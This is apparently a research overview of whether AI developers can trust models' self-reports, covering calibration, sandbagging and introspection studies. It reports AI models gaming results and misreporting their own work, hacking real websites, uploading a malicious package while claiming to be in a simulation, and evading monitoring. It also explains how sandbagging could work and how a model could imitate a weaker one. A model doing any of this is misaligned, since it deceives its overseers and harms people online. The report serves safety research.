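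In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The report's central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) lists the evidence from tests, where the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. He thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that models with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the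 tests and hide their skill.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. For example, it argues that a model attempting serious harm would probably have to try many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. This argument relies on a safeguard, but it works only if the model isn't good at avoiding the monitoring. In the backdoor example, an agent skilled enough at deception would defeat both protections at once.

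Anthropic assumes that models are more capable in other parts of its defences. According to thezvi, it mostly assumes that a model can escape from a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, and expects that a model could get past its classifiers when it mattered. A METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Because a person did the testing, this evidence about the safeguards doesn't depend on a model's willingness to attack them.

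A safeguard argument that starts from the right assumption about the model can still be wrong about whether the safeguards are configured correctly. Thezvi describes an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic didn't notice until it did a large review of past tests, prompted by events at OpenAI.

The August report also includes CoBench, a more measurable test of whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers. It measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of internal problems that the company's staff had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This is closer to what METR had asked for, because a future score above 85% would contradict a claim of inability. A low score could still reflect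 poor elicitation, but the training argument makes this less likely, since Anthropic has good reason to train its models to do such work well.

The August report also includes self-reports. Anthropic asked several models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, and none of them named the ones that most worried the company. This is some evidence that the models didn't know about those weaknesses, but a model that knew about one and hoped to use it would also leave it out, just as it would deny an ability it wanted to hide.

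Anthropic was more sceptical in its analysis of the cybersecurity incidents. In one, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public library of software, while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic compared this statement with the evidence available to the model, which clearly indicated that it was on the real internet, and with the model's actions, which were consistent with it knowing this. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not simulated. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so Anthropic had good reason not to accept its stated belief as an excuse.

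### Other companies and the European code

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was an inability argument that relied mostly on tests of the model's behaviour. A model that deliberately failed those tests would have undermined the whole case, but not an argument based only on safeguards.

METR has also begun to compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that started in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. An outside evaluator with this access can check claims about safeguards as well as ability, which someone testing the public product can't do.

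Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to use elicitation methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model, including the risk that the model is sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could manage. They also agree to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, partly because their tests may not have revealed everything a model can do. The code therefore requires companies to assume that their tests may have missed something, but not that a model has every dangerous ability.

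### How much ability to assume

The assumption that a model is capable until shown otherwise needs an upper limit. An electrician who treats an untested wire as live assumes that it carries mains voltage, not the voltage of a lightning bolt. Without a limit, a developer would have to assume that even a small translation model could design a new virus and defeat any security system. That would include the developer's own safeguards, so no argument that they were adequate could succeed, and the only safe decision would be never to run the model.

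A developer that gives no weight to a model's statements about its own abilities needs another way to limit what it assumes the model can do. One way is to compare the model with earlier ones. If last year's model could not do a task even after heavy elicitation, and the new one is only slightly larger and had similar training, the developer can reasonably assume a modest improvement. Anthropic uses this argument throughout its reports.

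Assuming a model is capable until shown otherwise works badly when progress is uneven. Thezvi describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of improvement. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which he equates with about a month of progress, but 12.5 points higher on CoBench. A developer who used the general index to decide how much extra ability to assume would have badly underestimated the change in the skill that mattered.

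Experience after release can also limit how capable a model is assumed to be, and METR relied on it for Opus 4.6. Millions of people trying to get the most out of a model are likely to discover abilities that a small team missed. But this evidence arrives only after the developer has taken the risk, and it reveals little about abilities that users have no reason to look for or that a model would use only in rare circumstances. It is most useful for setting assumptions about the next model.

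Developers can also set different levels of precaution for different models. In February 2026, Anthropic kept Opus 4.6 under its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that checked conversations as they happened. It left the older Claude Sonnet 4 under lighter protections because that model was noticeably weaker in both subjects. This sensibly avoids treating every model as the most dangerous one, but a model could then get lighter protections by doing badly on biology tests. Developers should therefore base the exemption on the model's size, training data and results after fine-tuning as well as on an ordinary test score.

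## How well models predict their own success

Developers who ignore a model's self-reports lose any accurate information those reports contain about its abilities. How much they lose depends partly on how well the model can predict its own success. Researchers can test this by comparing its predictions with its results on ordinary tasks, where it has no obvious incentive to misrepresent its abilities.

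### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models attempt ten tasks, and both solve the same four. Before starting, Model A rates its chance of success as high on every task, while Model B rates its chance as 40% on every task.

| Task | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 40% | Solved |
| 2 | 97% | 40% | Solved |
| 3 | 95% | 40% | Solved |
| 4 | 93% | 40% | Failed |
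| 5 | 90% | 40% | Solved |
| 6 | 88% | 40% | Failed |
| 7 | 85% | 40% | Failed |
| 8 | 80% | 40% | Failed |
| 9 | 75% | 40% | Failed |
| 10 | 70% | 40% | Failed |

Model A is badly calibrated because it predicts an average 87% chance of success but solves only 40% of the tasks. Model B is perfectly calibrated because it solves 40% of the tasks for which it predicted a 40% chance of success.

Model A is much better at discrimination, though. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a task the model will solve gets higher confidence than one it will fail, with ties counting as half. Four solved tasks and six failed ones make 24 pairs. Model A ranks 23 of them correctly, and its only mistake is putting task 4 above task 5, so its AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96. Every pair is a tie for Model B, so its AUROC is 0.5,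 the same as guessing.

An outsider who has Model A's past results can correct its overconfidence, a process researchers call recalibration. Model A has always succeeded when it forecast at least a 95% chance of success, and one time in seven when it forecast less. The outsider can therefore treat a forecast of 97% as near certainty and one of 88% as about 14%. Recalibration can't help with Model B, because no rule can turn its ten identical forecasts into different ones.

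Some studies report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.41 and Model B scores 0.24, so Model B looks like the better forecaster. But after recalibration, Model A scores 0.09 on the same ten tasks. A real correction would need hundreds of past tasks and would work only if the new tasks resembled the old ones, which is hard to establish for a dangerous skill that nobody has tested before.

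### Forecasts before an attempt

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues with introducing the "probability that I know", a model's estimate of whether it can answer a question. The 2022 paper showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. But knowing whether you know the capital of France is different from knowing whether you can repair a program, and later researchers studied tasks like program repair.

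Barkan, with Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, used 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. They tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. They turned off written reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the task first and report the result as a forecast.

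The models were overconfident but mostly discriminated better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. However, the Claude models' discrimination started low, and most of them still discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models.

### Forecasts when failure costs money

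In a second experiment, the researchers offered models contracts to solve programming tasks. A model earned $1 for a correct solution, lost $1 for a wrong one, and could decline any contract. It received nine offers in a row and learned the outcome of each contract it accepted before seeing the next offer. The researchers instructed it to treat a failure as a sign of overconfidence.

The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Leaving out the tasks that only some models could solve probably made the decisions easier than they would be in practice. Each model went through all 512 possible sequences of nine contracts, where each contract was either solvable or not.

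Accepting every contract, or a random half of them, would earn nothing on average, because the model could solve only half of the tasks. A model that accepted 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others would make an average of 20 cents per contract offered, and a model with perfect self-knowledge would make 50 cents.

GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed after it failed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Its ability to tell which tasks it could do, measured by AUROC, did not improve, but being more selective let it benefit from the ability it already had. Still, no model lowered its average forecast to 50%, although each could do only half of the tasks.

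The models usually accepted a contract when their stated confidence was above a fairly stable threshold. Barkan and his co-authors take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model had to write its forecast and then its decision in the same reply. A model that had just written "95%" might accept simply to be consistent.

*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), an earlier post from the same project, illustrates what recalibration can do by calculating what models would earn if somebody else used their forecasts to choose contracts. GPT-4.1's unadjusted forecasts were so high that using them would mean accepting every contract and earning nothing. With the best possible threshold, chosen using its actual results, the model would earn about 10 cents per contract. It could not earn the other 40 cents available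 because its discrimination was too weak. Recalibration also helped only when the mix of contracts was fairly balanced; when nearly all the tasks are solvable, for example, accepting every contract is hard to beat.

### Forecasts during longer work

In the third experiment, Barkan and his co-authors gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks, each of which required fixing a fault in an existing software project. A model could issue up to 70 commands per task, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the model learned more about the task.

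Most models did not get better at predicting their success as they worked. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, so the encouraging trend among Claude models on short tasks did not carry over to longer ones. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too. Models that could reason in writing did no better than models that couldn't.

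The experiments did not compare models with people, who are also often poor at predicting their own success. Barkan and his co-authors cite a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which language models' discrimination on trivia and hand-drawn pictures was usually at least as good as people's.

### Tests of later models

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 100 difficult software tasks. Before work began, a copy of each model read the task and the existing code and predicted whether another copy would succeed. Afterward, a copy reviewed the proposed solution and gave a new estimate.

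| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before | AUROC before | Average estimate after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |

All three models were very overconfident and poor at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. With only 100 tasks, the AUROC figures are uncertain. The range for GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts was 0.50 to 0.75, so it may have distinguished the two fairly well or not at all. Asking several models would not have helped much. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those predictions were right.

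Recalibration can achieve little when a model's estimates barely distinguish its successes from its failures. Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its finished work, which reduced the average gap between its confidence and its success rate from 42 points to 1. The correction didn't change how the estimates ranked the tasks, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58 and the estimates still gave little help in deciding which solutions to trust.

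The study also gives a rough idea of how far a denial should lower a developer's estimate that a model has an ability, when the model has no obvious reason to lie. The closest thing to a denial in the study is a forecast below 30%. Across all models and methods, 11% of forecasts for successful work were that low. For failed work, 62% of forecasts were 70% or higher, so at most 38% were below 30%. The likelihood ratio of a low forecast is therefore at least 11/38, or 0.29. A developer who started with an estimate of 20% could lower it to no less than about 7%, compared with 4% in the earlier invented example where capable models denied an ability only by mistake.

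Newer models have done better in some settings. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 for the later Claude Opus 4.6. Google's models also improved, from 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A human tester had the smallest gap. Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.10, where lower is better. Giving 76% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.18, so its individual estimates helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

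Forecasts of software work do much worse on the same comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of the tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Forecasting a 27% chance of success for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.20, while the model's own forecasts scored 0.34. For this kind of work, a developer would do better to use the model's track record than to take its forecasts at face value.

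### One attempt or many

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a server. They tested a large model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with further training. The table shows approximate results on 100 tasks, which the models attempted 32 times each.

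| Model | Average forecast | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 92% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 85% |

Measured on single attempts, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Their forecasts differed by only six points, so most of the gap came from their different success rates. The further training that produced Tmax-9B reduced overconfidence by 16 points, 13 of which came from solving more tasks. A model can therefore become less overconfident by getting better at the tasks, without learning much about its own abilities.

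A model's forecast of its own success may mean little without a track record. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The last column of the table is closer to what a safety team needs to know, because someone who wants to misuse a model can often try again after a failure. An ability that appears once in 32 attempts may still be dangerous. The models' forecasts were much closer to this column than to their success rates per attempt. This may be a coincidence, but it means a forecast can be far too high for a single attempt and slightly too low as an estimate of what the model can do. Recalibrating the forecasts using single attempts would make this underestimate much worse. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average forecast would fall from 80% to 42%, although the model could solve 85% of the tasks.

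Some of a model's apparent self-knowledge may only be an ability to recognise difficult tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the two by comparing several attempts at the same task. Two small models from the older Qwen2.5 family were good at telling easy tasks from hard ones early in their work, with an AUROC of about 0.83. They were worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, with an AUROC of about 0.65 over all steps. A rule based only on the number of steps taken did better, with 0.75 for one model and 0.68 for the other. An outside observer could count steps or judge a task's difficulty without asking the model.

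### Judging finished work

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models were slightly worse at telling success from failure after the work than before it, even though they could then see the result. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one case, the task was to add a display setting to a web browser. Before the work, a model gave a 45% chance of success because the task required the exact name of an internal setting. Another copy raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible-looking solution, which failed.

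Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex became less confident in good and bad solutions about equally, and an outsider could have done the same by lowering all of its estimates by a similar amount. The other two models lost more confidence in bad solutions, which suggests they got better at telling good solutions from bad ones, though the evidence was again weak.

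The models' confidence also fell during the work, but this was not very useful for predicting which tasks they would fail. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The drop was slightly larger on the tasks it went on to solve than on the ones it failed.

Suvarna and colleagues gave models 32 finished attempts at each task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and asked them to pick one that had worked. Choosing at random would have given a working solution 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have found one 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B picked a working solution from its own attempts 54% of the time, and GLM-5.2 picked one from the same attempts 65% of the time. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was.

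Newer and stronger models have also given misleading accounts of their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published. Adjusted for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

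Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would produce a higher score. Their working notes show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear how little those methods helped or how much they drew on earlier work.

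Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. But better self-knowledge would not have fixed the reports, because the notes already contained the missing information. In most of the forecasting studies, by contrast, a model may not have known that it would fail. This result is closer to the problem with denials of dangerous abilities, where the developer's main worry is that a model will leave out something it knows.

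In another case, a model seems to have missed its own mistake. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

These were a few research projects, and Epoch's staff found the problems by checking the work closely. They still have reason to do so, because *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

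### Self-knowledge as an aid to sandbagging

A model that could predict its own performance exactly could give more accurate reports of its abilities. It would also be better at sandbagging, because hitting a chosen low score requires predicting which questions it would otherwise get right.

Suppose a model aims to score 40% on a test so that it looks like an older, safer model. It predicts it would get 80% of the questions right, so it tries on half of them and deliberately fails the rest. If it can answer only 50% correctly, it will score 25%. Had it predicted 50%, it would have tried on 80% of the questions and scored 40%.

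*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* simulated sandbagging using the models' forecasts and results from its programming tasks. No model actually sandbagged. The researchers calculated what each one would have scored if it had relied on its forecasts to match GPT-4.1. In one version, the model could see the whole test in advance and deliberately failed the questions it was least sure about. In the other, it saw one question at a time and failed some at random.

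Every model undershot the target by so much that it scored below Llama Scout, the weakest model on the test. This included Claude Opus 4, one of the more capable models in the study. When each model's target was instead 70% of its true score, newer and more capable Claude models came closer to it, while the GPT and Llama models showed no trend.

Overconfidence could therefore help testers catch a sandbagging model, but only if they already have a good idea of what it should score. The blue team in the auditing game overestimated Yew's abilities and wrongly accused it of sandbagging. The effect also disappears when a model can solve every question, because its confidence is then justified. The researchers recommend including extremely hard questions in any test that triggers regulation, so that an overconfident model would still miss its target.

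This protection may not last. A model could learn from published research that models tend to be overconfident and correct its own forecasts as an outsider would, or a person helping it could make the correction. And if the aim is only to look incapable, a model doesn't need to hit a particular score, so it can sandbag with little information about its own abilities.

Better discrimination would also help a sandbagging model imitate a weaker one. If it knew which questions were hard for it, it could fail those and answer the easy ones. Otherwise, it might fail easy questions and solve hard ones, which a tester could notice.

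The earlier example of a developer with a 20% estimate shows how much more informative a denial could be if models knew their own abilities better. Suppose every model knew exactly whether it had the dangerous ability. Incapable models would always deny it, and honest capable models never would. If half of the capable models lied and denied it, a denial would lower the estimate to 11%, compared with 18.6% when models also made mistakes. That 11% comes entirely from capable models that lie, and the developer can't tell whether a model is one of them from its good record of forecasting success on ordinary programming tasks.

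## What introspection research says about self-reports

A good forecasting record doesn't show whether a model draws on something in its own internal activity or guesses from the task, as an outsider could. The difference matters most for untested abilities, because a guess based on what similar models can do will be wrong about an unusual model. Introspection researchers try to distinguish the two by testing whether a model's statements about its internal states depend on those states. They mostly leave aside whether the model is conscious.

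### Four criteria, applied to a denial

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, which rules out a model inferring its state from what it has already written. Finally, the model must have a metacognitive representation, meaning that it internally represents the fact about itself before or while stating it.

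Suppose a tester asks a model to repair a failed cell culture, and it replies "I cannot do this."

A model's claim that it can't do a task is accurate if the model would fail even under favourable conditions, which testers can only find out through elicitation. Lindsey notes that models sometimes claim to lack knowledge they have.

A model's statement about itself can be accurate but ungrounded, meaning that it doesn't depend on the fact it describes. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, just because it was trained to write that. Similarly, a model that has learned to deny any skill with cell cultures might be right today, but if its developer then taught it the skill and changed nothing else, the model would still deny having it.

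**Internality.** If the model attempts the repair, gets it wrong and then says it can't do it, it may only be inferring this from its failed attempt. That inference is sensible, but the tester could make it too by reading the attempt.

Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation requires a model to recognise its internal state before describing it. Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model answers "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation makes that word more likely, so it fails the criterion. A model might similarly say "I cannot do this" out of a trained habit of refusing, without first assessing whether it could do the task. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether models meet this criterion.

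These criteria suit a passing state, such as a thought about bread, better than an ability, which may have no single internal state for the reply to describe. The closest thing might be a sense of familiarity. Lindsey cites work that identified circuits involved in telling known names from unknown ones, and such a circuit could be the basis for the statement "I don't know who that is." It is much less clear what could be the basis for "I could not plan a month of laboratory work."

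Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less demanding standard, requiring only that a report is accurate and that a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. One report from Google's Gemini fails even this standard. When they asked it to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They think it was imitating human writers.

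Comșa and Shanahan's other example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When they asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. After they told it that it did, it correctly judged a low setting to be low, because its recent replies had been consistent and unadventurous. At a high setting, it again denied having a temperature. They accept the low-setting answer as a minimal case of introspection, since the setting shaped the replies and the replies shaped the answer. It would not count under Lindsey's criteria, because anyone could have inferred the same thing from the text.

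Gemini had no apparent reason to hide its temperature setting. Its false denial probably reflects what it had learned to write about itself. A model could falsely deny having an ability for the same reason.

### Does a model know itself better than others know it?

People seem to have privileged access to their own minds. A student worrying about her grandmother in class knows what she is thinking, while everyone around her has to guess. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of whether language models have similar access. They compared how well a model predicted its own behaviour with how well another model predicted it after being trained on the same kind of examples.

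The questions were about simple properties of a reply, such as whether the model would give an even or odd number if asked to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6. The model had to predict this without reasoning in writing, and the researchers then checked the prediction by giving it the sequence separately. They trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o in the same way on examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own answers more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. Every model they tested had some advantage in predicting itself.

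In a second experiment, the researchers took a model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further to change that behaviour, without giving it examples of how to describe the change. Its predictions still changed to match the new behaviour, which is good evidence of grounding.

The advantage was real but narrow. Before the special training, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Models also struggled when a prediction depended on a long reply, such as a story. The training did not help them with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

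Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would answer and then report a property of that answer. This would explain why models have trouble predicting properties of stories they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story internally before writing its first word. A model would have the same trouble predicting how it would carry out a month of laboratory work or an attack on a company's network, and developers worry most about abilities of this kind.

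*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which models showed no privileged access when questioned about their understanding of language. This doesn't contradict the result for Llama and GPT-4o, since a model could have privileged access to some facts about itself and not to others. So a developer can't assume such access for a new kind of fact.

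The comparison also depends on how much information and computing power the outside observer has. Geiping points out that an observer with unlimited amounts of both could predict anything a model does, for example by running an exact copy. Developers have an exact copy, so for a short, safe task they can run the model and see what it does. Privileged access would be most useful to them when running the task is slow, expensive or dangerous.

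### Planting a thought

To test whether a model's self-report is grounded in the internal state it describes, researchers need to change that state and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey does this with concept injection, which adds a chosen concept to a model's internal activity.

To find a pattern that stands for a concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. In new conversations, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. In some of these conversations, Lindsey added the pattern for dust to the activations at one layer, at a chosen strength. In the rest, Lindsey left the activations unchanged, so that any reported thought would be a false alarm.

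Another model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes replies in which the model detects the injection only after it has started writing about the concept, such as dust.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought about 20% of the time at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. They gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3% at the 95% confidence level. A correct report was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial was only weak evidence that there was none. If every failure was a plain denial, a denial would be about 0.8 times as likely with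 an injection as without one.

In some cases, the model denied detecting an injected concept but mentioned it anyway. When researchers injected the concept "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly affected the model's wording, but not its answer about whether it detected an injected thought.

Lindsey tested whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the concept. When invited to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still detected 18% of injections.

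Opus 4.1 rarely detected an injected concept unless it was told what to look for. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept. A developer who relied on models to report such information unprompted would miss nearly all of it.

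In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked about it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intended and sometimes explained why. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on its internal state, and someone who could alter that state could make the account false.

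### When "I notice nothing" is the default answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how detection works in models that anyone can download, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Before it was trained to be an assistant, this model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers carried no information. After that training, it stopped giving false alarms but missed most injections.

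When asked whether it detects an injected concept, the trained model answers no by default because certain features in its later layers promote that answer. An injected concept can activate earlier features that suppress this effect, but if the suppression is too weak, the model still answers no.

The researchers suspected that learning to refuse requests had also taught the model to deny having thoughts. To test this, they projected out its refusal direction, a kind of ablation that developers can also use to get past refusals in capability tests. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

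These figures give the likelihood ratio of the answer "I notice nothing", which is 0.89 (89.2/100) for the ordinary model and 0.39 (36.2/92.7) with the refusal direction removed. The table shows how this answer changes the estimate of someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance of an injection.

| Version of the model | Injections detected | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of "I notice nothing" | Chance of an injection after that answer |
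|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.8% | 0% | 0.89 | 47% |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.39 | 28% |

After the ablation, the model's denials went from nearly worthless to moderately informative. Its claims to have detected something became less reliable because it now gave false alarms. Such a claim had been close to proof in the ordinary model, but now it would raise a 50% estimate that a concept had been injected to about 90%. The model also remained poor at naming what it had detected. It both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of injection trials, up from 4.6%.

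Four other models showed similar improvements. On Gemma, the researchers got even better results with a second method, in which they trained a single vector to add to the model's activity. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the training, without increasing false alarms. Both results suggest that the ordinary model denied having a good deal of information that it could have reported.

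These findings concern injected concepts, not abilities. An injected concept is a disturbance that researchers have just added to the model, and the mechanism they found responds to disturbances. A model's knowledge of virology is part of its normal state, so there is no reason to expect the same mechanism to react to it. A developer therefore can't apply the ratio of 0.39 to a model's denial that it has weapons-related abilities. More generally, training can make denial a default answer. Researchers could test whether removing the refusal direction also makes models more accurate about abilities that are already known.

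The ratio can differ greatly even between versions of one model. OLMo 3.1's developers published a copy from each stage of training. The copy trained to imitate good answers claimed to detect injections 11.5 percentage points more often when there were none than when there were, so taking its answers at face value would have been worse than ignoring them. The next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, produced a copy that could tell injections from ordinary trials, although neither stage was designed to teach introspection.

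### Introspection or a warning light?

Models may detect that something is abnormal without having access to a particular thought, just as a driver can notice that a car is pulling to one side without knowing anything about its steering. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this objection, along with other researchers' evidence that injections work partly by making models more inclined to say yes.

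In their own experiment, a general tendency to say yes would help a model much less. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked it to name the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first piece of its reply, so it could not use its own earlier text as a clue. Three small models identified the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten words.

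Those averages somewhat overstate the models' performance, because the researchers kept only the concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. The results also depended on details that should not matter. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues also found that a small group of components, which they call gate heads, influences whether the model reports anything. When they reset these components to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even when other components still supplied information about the position. A model can therefore contain information that contradicts its answer, with no sign of a decision to conceal it.

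This leaves open whether detecting a disturbance counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues think it does if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. For a developer interested in a model's abilities, the label matters less than what the mechanism can detect, and a mechanism that only detects disturbances would not help.

### Training models to describe what they have learned

Since ordinary self-reports leave out so much, researchers have tried training models to give better ones. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) began by fine-tuning hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have different known behaviours. One copy introduced errors when asked to correct spelling. Another played down fire risks, and some were password-locked on mathematics questions.

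They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be attached to any of the copies. During training, they attached it to one copy after another, asked general questions such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted the adapter until the copies described their own behaviours. In a final stage, they trained it to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones. They hoped the adapter would then work on a new copy whose behaviour it had not been trained to describe.

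They tested this on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden faults, such as promoting Russia's interests. The models had been trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of one auditing tool, then made ten guesses about the fault. With the adapter, one of the guesses was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examined a model's internals.

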